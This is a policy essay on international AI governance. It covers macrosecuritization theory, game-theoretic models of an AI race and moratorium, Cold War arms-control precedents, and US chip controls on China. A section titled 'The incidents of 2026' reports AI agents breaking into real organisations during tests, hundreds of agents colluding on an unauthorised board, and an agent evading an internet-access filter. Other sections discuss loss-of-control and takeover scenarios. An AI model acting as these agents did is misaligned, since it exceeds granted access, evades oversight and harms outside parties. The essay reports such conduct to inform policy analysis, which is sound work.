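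All three of Sears's conditions favoured the national narrative. The American monopoly was temporary and Soviet armies occupied eastern Europe, so both governments expected the balance of power to shift. The scientists who argued for control had less influence in Washington than the officers and legislators who wanted to guard the secret. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

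The United States was asking the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb permanently while American scientists kept the knowledge of how to build one. The Soviet Union would also have had to admit foreign managers to its mines and factories, which would have exposed much else about a closed country. Even a Soviet leader who feared atomic war as much as the American scientists did might have refused those terms.

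President Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later governments signed a convention banning the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The United States gave up little, because Nixon's advisers doubted the weapons' military value and the country already had nuclear weapons. Although the convention looked like a success, it had no inspections and failed for about two decades to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its two most important members, which secretly expanded its programme after signing.

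AI resembles the atomic case more than the biological one, since governments expect it to be extremely useful. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which applies Sears's theory, argues that Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay promotes national securitization though it is framed as a forecast, and that the essay makes a dangerous contest more likely by describing it as inevitable. The effect of a single essay is hard to establish, but Chinese advocates of safety rules have made much the same criticism of the American government's AI plan.

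### Doubts about speaking for humanity

Sears thought that a threat to humanity's survival was logically a threat to every nation's survival, so states that ignored it were acting against the core assumption of realist theory. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They point out that a state that removes a threat to humanity can expose itself to a more likely threat. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

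In the same example, an agreement with inspections would have to cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to below 10 percent for the government to do better by holding back.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a different objection to Sears. They ask who gets to define humanity and choose the measures that protect it, and they worry that the most powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's. An agreement between the United States and China to stop others from building advanced AI would invite this suspicion. India or Brazil might see a ban that preserved those two countries' lead as an attempt to hold other countries back, and would then have little reason to help enforce it.

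They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which is uncertain and may be distant. Emergency powers suit a threat that people expect to pass, but using them against a permanent risk could justify surveillance and exceptional measures with no obvious end.

Governments that all warn of losing control of AI could still be far from agreeing on a common rule. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, describes official rhetoric about AI threats converging while AI governance remains fragmented. It attributes this difference to institutions, because each administration responds with the kind of measure it already knows how to produce.

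### Why governments kept the bomb

In Sears's theory, rivalry is the main obstacle. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on his work and adds reasons why governments might keep a dangerous technology even as rivalry eases.

When scientists invented the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity or called for extraordinary measures. By the time most governments recognised the danger, armies, alliances and strategies had formed around nuclear weapons, which made the weapons hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do.

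Nuclear weapons also seem to make major war less frequent but far more destructive if it comes. Governments and voters tend to neglect such rare catastrophes. If nuclear deterrence had a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year (an invented figure), a leader would face a risk of about 2 percent over a four-year term, but the risk over a century would be about 39 percent. Each leader could reasonably leave the problem to the next one. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the nearest generations enjoy most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later ones.

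Surveys fit this explanation. Many Americans and Russians have thought they were quite likely to die in a nuclear war, but few have named nuclear war among their country's main problems. They see it as something in the distant future that they can do nothing about. A fear that people don't act on is unlikely to keep a government enforcing a burdensome limit.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They too relate the failures to how people think about time, since those who make such attempts ask their audience to believe that humanity's time could run out.

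Whether AI follows the same path depends partly on whether developers must solve the control problem once or repeatedly. If they had to solve it only once, governments might accept a short, strict limit. The lock-in paper takes seriously the possibility that controlling AI will be a continuing task, with a small chance of failure at each new level of capability. Each new system would then offer immediate money and power at a risk that seemed acceptable, so governments would always be tempted to permit one more. Joint limits would have to last indefinitely, which is what enforcement coalitions find hardest.

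### The race as a trust dilemma

Some writers think that an appeal to humanity is unnecessary because each state's own interest favours restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue this from the beliefs of people who want to race. They say that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it gains a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent, and only if governments understand this and put their own survival first.

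These beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was complete. Successful secrecy would prevent spies from helping the rival keep pace, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack. A system able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid improvement needed to build it would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the leader kept control of the system, the few people directing it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

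Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The payoffs below, taken from their illustration, show what a state receives from each choice. Their table lists the two mixed outcomes in an order that, read in the usual way, would make holding back best in every case, so the order here follows their explanation instead.

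| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint brings 10p on average and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p exceeds 1/9 (about 11 percent). They therefore think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and that a treaty might need little enforcement beyond each side's fear of restarting the race. A coalition with such payoffs would hardly suffer from fatigue, because no member would want to leave while the others stayed.

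The result depends on the table's payoff of zero for a state that holds back while its rival races, which is only one point worse than the payoff for a race. But a government that puts survival first would regard being at its rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If the table gave that outcome −20 instead, restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of the rival holding back exceeded 72 percent. The situation would still be a trust dilemma, but the parties would need strong verification and continuous proof that it worked.

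The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant American aim has been to stay generally ahead of China in technology. Someone who wants a larger market share or somewhat better weapons can reject their premises and keep competing. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could ever control AI in general, because military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and inspectors would see too many secrets. They think an agreement limited to superintelligence is more promising because such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. If developers learned to train powerful systems on smaller or scattered clusters, satellites would be less useful for detecting these projects.

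### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, uses a formal model to try to estimate how much fear a moratorium would require. In the model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

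A state that wins safely receives 1, and one that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If control is lost, both states suffer a harm of C, measured relative to the value of a safe win. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman capped this harm at the benefit of winning. Here C can be larger than 1, because the harm of extinction would exceed the benefit of victory.

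The states' chances of winning depend on how far one is ahead and on σ, the technological uncertainty about superintelligence. With r for the risk that racing brings and q for a state's chance of losing if both states choose the same policy, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

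If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing and racing are equally good when C is about 1.6. The same formulas give the thresholds below for other cases.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
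|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Equal states, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same contest | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that these thresholds create. In the first row, where the states are equal, both race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption), and both pause without needing any assurance if C is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). If C is between those values, they are in Trust, where either a race or a mutual pause is stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. When one state clearly leads, Subversion is also possible, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In the last two rows this happens when C is between 1.4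 and 3.6.

If export controls widen the American lead, the model implies that China would join a pause only at a higher level of fear, 3.6 rather than 1.6 on these figures. The wider lead would also make the United States more willing to pause, though American officials have shown little wish to use a lead that way.

States that pause under this model's "moratorium" still have a chance of building superintelligence, and if they build it, they do so safely. The payoffs therefore fit careful development better than a ban, which would keep both sides from building superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

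The model also assumes that both states know C, but the American and Chinese governments may estimate it very differently, and each has to guess the other's estimate. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that leaders face elections that reward short-term decisions. They expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. The game is also played only once, so it does not directly show whether a pause would last ten years.

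### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked.

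At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training evaded a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

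People regained control each time, so none of these events was a full loss of control. But they happened at leading American companies that employ many safety researchers, which is evidence against the idea that only a careless rival would let a system escape. Officials in Beijing could instead conclude that the United States is the careless rival.

The incidents strengthened existing calls for restraint. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed it. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also arguing for slower AI development.

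The limits that followed were voluntary. OpenAI could end its pause whenever it chose, and the White House accord left companies to police themselves. By December, the binding measures furthest along in Washington were in the defence package, which mostly restricts what China can buy. Congress had begun considering those measures before the incidents.

The incidents may have done more to advance talks with China. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Washington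 said both sides had agreed to the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

If hundreds of American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking. An incident channel could keep them from wrongly concluding that it was, without limiting what either country builds. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the test ban followed years of negotiation, and the AI dialogue had no draft treaty to work on.

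These events are only a weak test of the two arguments from self-interest. Talks between rivals fit a trust dilemma, because each side needs to learn whether the other would hold back. But the American government also promised not to slow AI down and had allowed sales of powerful chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the first superintelligence to decide who ruled the world. Its leaders may think the harm from losing control falls below the model's threshold, or not believe in a decisive advantage, or not trust Beijing, and they would behave much the same in each case.

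### Whether concern has lasted

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

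These figures are consistent with concern that has lasted two and a half years, though they do not show it rising. The polls asked different questions, and the most recent came from the organisation that was campaigning for the ban. They also predate the incidents of 2026. Most important, respondents could agree that a danger exists without giving anything up. The nuclear surveys suggest that people can believe in the danger of a catastrophe for decades without wanting their government to give up much to prevent it. Two of the seven researchers behind the model are also affiliated with the institute.

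The record is worse on policy, which is a more demanding test. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and in June the United States replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in the name of its institute. Both bodies still test advanced models, so the governments kept some of the expertise but gave safety less prominence. None of the measures had required anyone to stop developing AI.

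Public fear of Russia fell quickly while the EU's sanctions remained. By contrast, concern about AI seems to have held up better among the public than among officials, perhaps because no institution forced governments to renew their commitments together.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Many specialists doubt that present methods will produce a system that could permanently escape human control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all mainly non-physical work. Their median estimate, assuming this happens this century, was around 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*,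 2026). The institute has said that recent results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

Sceptics can also question the estimates of risk. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent from surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate for extinction itself is often about 5 percent. Nobody has observed such an outcome, so these estimates are opinions, and AI researchers have no proven skill at forecasting AI's effects on civilisation.

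The estimated risk of losing control matters a great deal. In the model, a state that accepts less risk also gains less speed. If racing instead gave two equal states the same gain in speed whatever the risk, C would have to exceed about 7 at a 5 percent risk and about 38 at a 1 percent risk before either would join a pause. At 30 percent, a C of 0.3 would be enough. A government that accepted the sceptics' estimate would join only if it thought losing control was dozens of times as bad as winning was good, which it might if it took extinction seriously.

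The incidents of 2026 also have a less alarming interpretation, which is that companies gave hacking tools to systems they had told to hack and then failed to isolate them properly. If so, the remedy is better security in testing, which each company can adopt without a treaty. This interpretation does not explain why hundreds of agents cooperated on a board that nobody had set up for them, but unexpected cooperation is still far from resistance to being switched off.

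Doubts about superintelligence can also weaken the case for racing, because if present methods may never produce it, the prize that justifies the race may not exist. In the model, greater technological uncertainty halves the cost at which equal states would join a pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. A government persuaded by LeCun would fear AI less, but it would also give up less by agreeing not to build superintelligence.

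## Denial by a bloc or agreement with the rival

In 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls on China while opening a dialogue with Beijing about AI. The first policy points towards denial by a bloc and the second towards an agreement that includes China. The two designs differ in who belongs, whom they restrict and how members enforce the limits.

| | Denial by a bloc | Agreement with the rival |
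|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Allies that make the goods or ship them | The rival and, if the agreement is universal, any state that accepts the rules |
| **Target** | A named country | Anyone who breaks the rules |
| **What it limits** | The members' exports | The parties' own AI development, and often exports to outsiders |
| **How members find breaches** | Licence records, customs checks, intelligence on smugglers | Monitoring inside every party's territory, or by satellite |
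| **Who punishes** | Each government prosecutes its own exporters, and the leader may penalise allies | The other parties, mainly by resuming what they gave up |

Fear of China in particular suits denial by a bloc. Governments that share this fear need only agree on whom to refuse, and they can refuse a whole country without deciding which of its companies are dangerous. They also do not have to open their own laboratories to inspectors. But a coalition against China cannot include the Chinese government. Beijing would help enforce a limit only if it feared something that the limit prevents, such as a terrorist's use of AI, an AI system that nobody can stop, or American military AI.

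Violations are harder to punish under an agreement with the rival than within a bloc. A bloc's governments can fine or imprison their own exporters without the target's consent. If the United States or China broke a joint agreement, no court could compel it to stop, and the other country's main remedy would be to start building again. Three earlier arrangements that included both Washington and Moscow show how rivals have dealt with these problems.

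### Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement

After CoCom closed, its members wanted a successor that their former enemies could join. When governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, they agreed that it would "not be directed against any state or group of states". A WTO table lists Russia among the founding members. Members share common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government applies them at its "national discretion". Members tell one another about sales they have refused, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse too. The rules therefore allow backfill, in which one member makes a sale that another has refused, whereas CoCom's members could veto such sales.

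Ford (2022), who ran nonproliferation policy at the US State Department, explains in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that Wassenaar targeted Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, though its text did not name them. Western governments assumed that the great powers had stopped competing and hoped that membership would accustom the formerly communist countries to Western norms. Washington dropped its objections to Russia's membership after Moscow agreed not to sell Iran equipment for extracting plutonium.

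That assumption failed, and Russia kept its vote. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control lists by consensus, so Russia can block new controls on emerging technologies. It can also prevent members from removing old ones, even when a smaller country needs the goods to defend itself against Russia. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, more than thirty governments coordinated export controls on Russia outside the arrangement. Wassenaar has survived for thirty years, probably because it requires so little of its members. It is still useful because many governments copy its lists into their own laws, but its survival does not show that its members are willing to give up sales.

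Ford would keep Wassenaar and add smaller groups of like-minded states within it. He also wants controls that cover whole countries. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the armed forces can draw on civilian technology, so a licensing officer learns little from finding that a buyer is a civilian company. Bhandari (2024), in *COCOM 2.0*, goes further and proposes a new committee on CoCom's model, with chip companies as observers. It would also include countries that make no chipmaking tools, because Chinese firms may have evaded the 2022 controls through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, where some leading American chip firms' sales rose fivefold in a year. He acknowledges that targeted firms could stockpile while the committee deliberated.

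### Cold War rivals in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, decided to organise the main exporters of nuclear technology. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he chose a small, quiet meeting over a public conference, and how his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should attend. The State Department approached Moscow in October, and the Soviet government had agreed by December. Officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975 and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

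The Soviet Union had its own reasons to join. It had given China nuclear assistance from 1955, but grew alarmed at Mao's ambitions and cancelled the cooperation in 1961, three years before China tested a bomb. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Carnegie Endowment, 2017) describes the superpowers cooperating for the rest of the Cold War. Moscow monitored its clients East Germany and North Korea, while Washington monitored West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea. They also shared intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme. According to one account, they understood that "we would keep our politics out of the NSG".

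Ford attributes this cooperation to the interests the two states shared as nuclear powers. Each new nuclear state would weaken their advantage over smaller countries and add another way for a nuclear war to start by accident. The NSG's rules also placed little burden on the superpowers, because they applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons and did not require either superpower to give up warheads. British officials insisted that the guidelines must not affect Britain's status as a nuclear power, according to records examined in *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025).

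France, an American ally, held the Nuclear Suppliers Group back most. French officials feared that countries without nuclear industries would see the exporters as a cartel, and they told their British counterparts that they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. Kissinger won them over by promising that every agreement would require consensus. France then refused to make buyers place all their nuclear facilities under international inspection, and the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. British officials had known since 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled goods for its nuclear programme, but without meetings, suppliers took several years to coordinate controls on some of those goods. The group's published guidelines remained in place throughout.

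The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War revived the group, and in 1992 its members adopted the inspection rule that France had resisted. But members soon made exceptions for friendly countries. Russia sent India reactor fuel in 2001, claiming a safety exemption. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India altogether, and China went on to supply Pakistan with more reactors. The great powers still feared the spread of nuclear weapons, but they came to value particular customers and allies more than a strict rule.

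The United States and China could copy this arrangement for AI. They might agree, for example, to keep anyone else from getting systems that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, without limiting their own laboratories. That would take less trust than limiting each other. But uranium enrichment needs a factory, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it, and Chinese companies have released many. Countries outside the arrangement would probably also raise the objection France anticipated. Most important, the arrangement would do little to keep the two countries' own laboratories from losing control of their AI systems.

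### How rivals limited themselves in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are a better precedent for limits on the rivals themselves. They began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

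The two governments limited defences because each feared the other's missiles. A country with a good defence could strike first, destroy many of its opponent's missiles on the ground and intercept the few fired in return. Its opponent would therefore build more missiles to be sure that some got through. If neither side could defend itself, both had less reason to strike first or to keep building. Fear of a rival's weapons supported a limit on both sides, but under conditions that may be hard to reproduce.

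**Rough parity.** In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and refused an American plan that would have kept it from building one. By 1972 it had about 2,360 missile launchers to the United States' 1,710. The United States had more warheads, because it alone had missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets, as Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* points out. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* lists the problem of comparing these forces among the difficulties of the talks. Yet neither country was so far behind that a freeze would leave it at the other's mercy, or so far ahead that it expected to win by refusing one.

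**Verification without inspectors.** Each country checked the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. The treaty, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), barred both sides from interfering with these means or deliberately hiding weapons from them, but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. They could take disputes to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission (also described in NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*).

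American officials spent 1969 and 1970 working out how large a violation the Soviet Union could conceal. Fifty hidden missiles would have added only about 2 percent to the Soviet total and would not have enabled a successful surprise attack, so satellites did not have to be perfect.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to be friends or share the same aims to reach these agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: disarmament, stability and advantage. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) reviews the work of some recent scholars who think American aims in SALT were far more competitive than the usual account allows. The negotiators did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add thousands. An AI agreement that limited computing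 power could likewise lead rivals to compete on better algorithms.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years without an outside coalition to enforce it. In 1983 American satellites discovered a radar in Siberia that violated the treaty. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, but neither side withdrew. The United States left in 2002, mainly because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia could still have destroyed the United States, but it was no longer the country that American officials feared most. The limits on offensive missiles did not last as long. President Carter signed a second agreement in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

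Agreements with the rival can also weaken a bloc. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* argues that states can use arms limitation deals to divide their adversaries. An AI deal might have that effect even if nobody intended it. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for Chinese promises, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have angered Beijing and given up sales for a policy that Washington had traded away, and they would be slower to join future controls.

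### A bloc first and a deal later

Some writers want to build a bloc now and use its strength to obtain an agreement. The best-known proposal is in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. He expects any early treaty to collapse, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and each side would be tempted to break out. He therefore wants the United States and its closest allies to build superintelligence together, and a wider group of countries to support them in return for a share of the benefits. Once it was clear that this coalition would win, it would offer to respect China's sovereignty and share the peaceful uses of the technology if China accepted limits.

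Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, proposed a less ambitious bloc that year in his article *Chips for Peace*. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, chiefly through controls on AI chips. Denying chips to non-members would thus protect limits that members had placed on themselves. An outside country could gain access by accepting the same rules, whereas China has no such option under the existing chip controls.

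Offering a deal from a position of strength has a poor record with near-equals. The Soviet Union refused the American offer of 1946, and the two countries limited their missiles only after the American lead had gone. Smaller states have been more willing to accept such deals. Most countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as states without nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. A chip bloc could probably attract Brazil or Indonesia in the same way. China has the engineers, money and electricity to build its own systems, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's.

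Aschenbrenner could answer that nuclear history is a bad guide, because the Soviet Union could catch up after 1945, whereas a country that came second to superintelligence might never catch up. In that case China would accept the deal because it had no alternative. But if China's leaders believed they could never catch up, they would also have the motive that Katzke and Futerman describe for a preventive attack, and the danger would be greatest in the years before anyone could offer the deal.

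*Against Aschenbrenner* replies that a government cannot easily switch between the two policies. To fund a crash programme, American leaders would have to persuade the public that national survival depends on beating China. After that, any politician who proposed slowing down or sharing the technology would seem to be giving in to the enemy. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany's programme had failed. The paper also argues that bargaining should be easier before superintelligence exists, because neither side would have to give up something it already had, as the United States would have had to do with its atomic bombs in 1946.

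The 1972 agreements count against the strongest form of this reply, because two governments that had presented each other as mortal enemies for a quarter of a century agreed to limit their weapons. The NSG's founders also cooperated during the same rivalry. National framing evidently does not rule out cooperation, though it seems to have narrowed it. The superpowers agreed to limit particular weapons and to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb, but an earlier plan for international ownership of atomic energy had failed. A bloc that treated China as the enemy might still reach a narrow deal with it, for example on AI in nuclear command systems, but would find it much harder to give an international body authority over its own laboratories.

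### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of mutual restraint that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country's AI project seemed likely to give it dominance over the others, its rivals could disable the project. They might start by spying, then covertly spoil a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no country would try to gain dominance. The same strategy would have the great powers keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, much as the founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) tried to keep the bomb from other states.

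This arrangement would suffer less from enforcement fatigue than export controls do, because exporters lose no sales while the threat works. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt its stability. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. They point out that each country must be able to see its rival's progress and interrupt it. Laboratories would therefore need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but too weak to keep out foreign governments. Projects would become harder to see and interrupt if developers learned to spread the work over smaller sites.

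The SALT agreements forbade each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to watch it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose interference as the means of enforcement, and a mistake could start a war. For example, a government might mistake stray AI agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face, for the start of an attack. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control as medium, though these ratings are their own judgements and favour the policy they prefer.

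### A treaty draft that includes both powers

Barnett and Scher prefer what they call an "Off Switch". Governments would build the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development before they agreed to use them. A government that doubted the danger could join at this stage, because it would be committing only to building the ability to stop. Barnett and Scher estimate that a halt might last decades, until researchers could show that development was safe to resume.

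Their institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a halt under a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other states. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the proposed limit. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit, even at their peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

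The draft is much more intrusive than the 1972 agreements. Chips can be counted, like missiles, and satellites can see large data centres, but a hidden cluster might matter far more than fifty hidden missiles, since one successful project could be enough to create superintelligence. Members therefore need inspectors and records of individual chips. The draft also prohibits research into more efficient training methods that would let developers do more with the permitted computing power. Satellites cannot detect such research, because it may need only a few people and a modest number of computers. The drafters expect that progress in AI could make their scheme less effective, and they concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

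Parity is harder to judge because the two countries' models were close in quality by early 2025, but the United States had far more computing infrastructure. A freeze on models might look fair to both, but a freeze on data centres would preserve a large American advantage, and Beijing would probably resist it as Moscow resisted the 1946 plan. The draft's equal ceilings on training avoid part of this problem. But if the two countries stopped trusting the agreement, the one with more chips could resume training much faster.

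### Whether denial makes China bargain

People who want denial now and a deal later have to assume that withholding chips will make China more willing to bargain. It may instead make China determined to do without American chips. Which happens depends on how long China would take to replace them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access to foreign chips costs a country 50 a year. It could build its own chip industry in eight years for 100, so holding out would cost 500 in total. Or it could regain its supplies by accepting limits on its AI that cost 30 a year for fifteen years, or 450 in total. It would choose the deal. Three years later, if its industry had advanced on schedule, holding out would cost only about 310 more, and it would refuse the same deal. If it expected its supplier to cut it off again, it would build the industry even if it signed. The deal would then cost 550,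 and it would refuse from the start.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls of October 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, included ambitious targets for domestic production. The controls changed the incentives of Chinese companies. Chipmakers had normally chosen proven foreign machines over local ones, but since the controls Chinese toolmakers have found willing customers, which helps to explain why their share of the home market more than doubled in a few years. In May 2024 the government started the third phase of its fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together.

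Denial has had mixed results. In 2023 Huawei surprised many American officials by releasing a phone whose processor the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with a process two generations behind the best. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of what Nvidia produces. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. The denial of these machines began in 2019, so on those dates it would have given the West nine to eleven years.

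China has bargained, but over the controls themselves. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Ten days later Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers need for magnets and electronics and that are mostly refined in China. At the end of October Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China had responded with controls of its own and won relief without accepting any limit on its AI.

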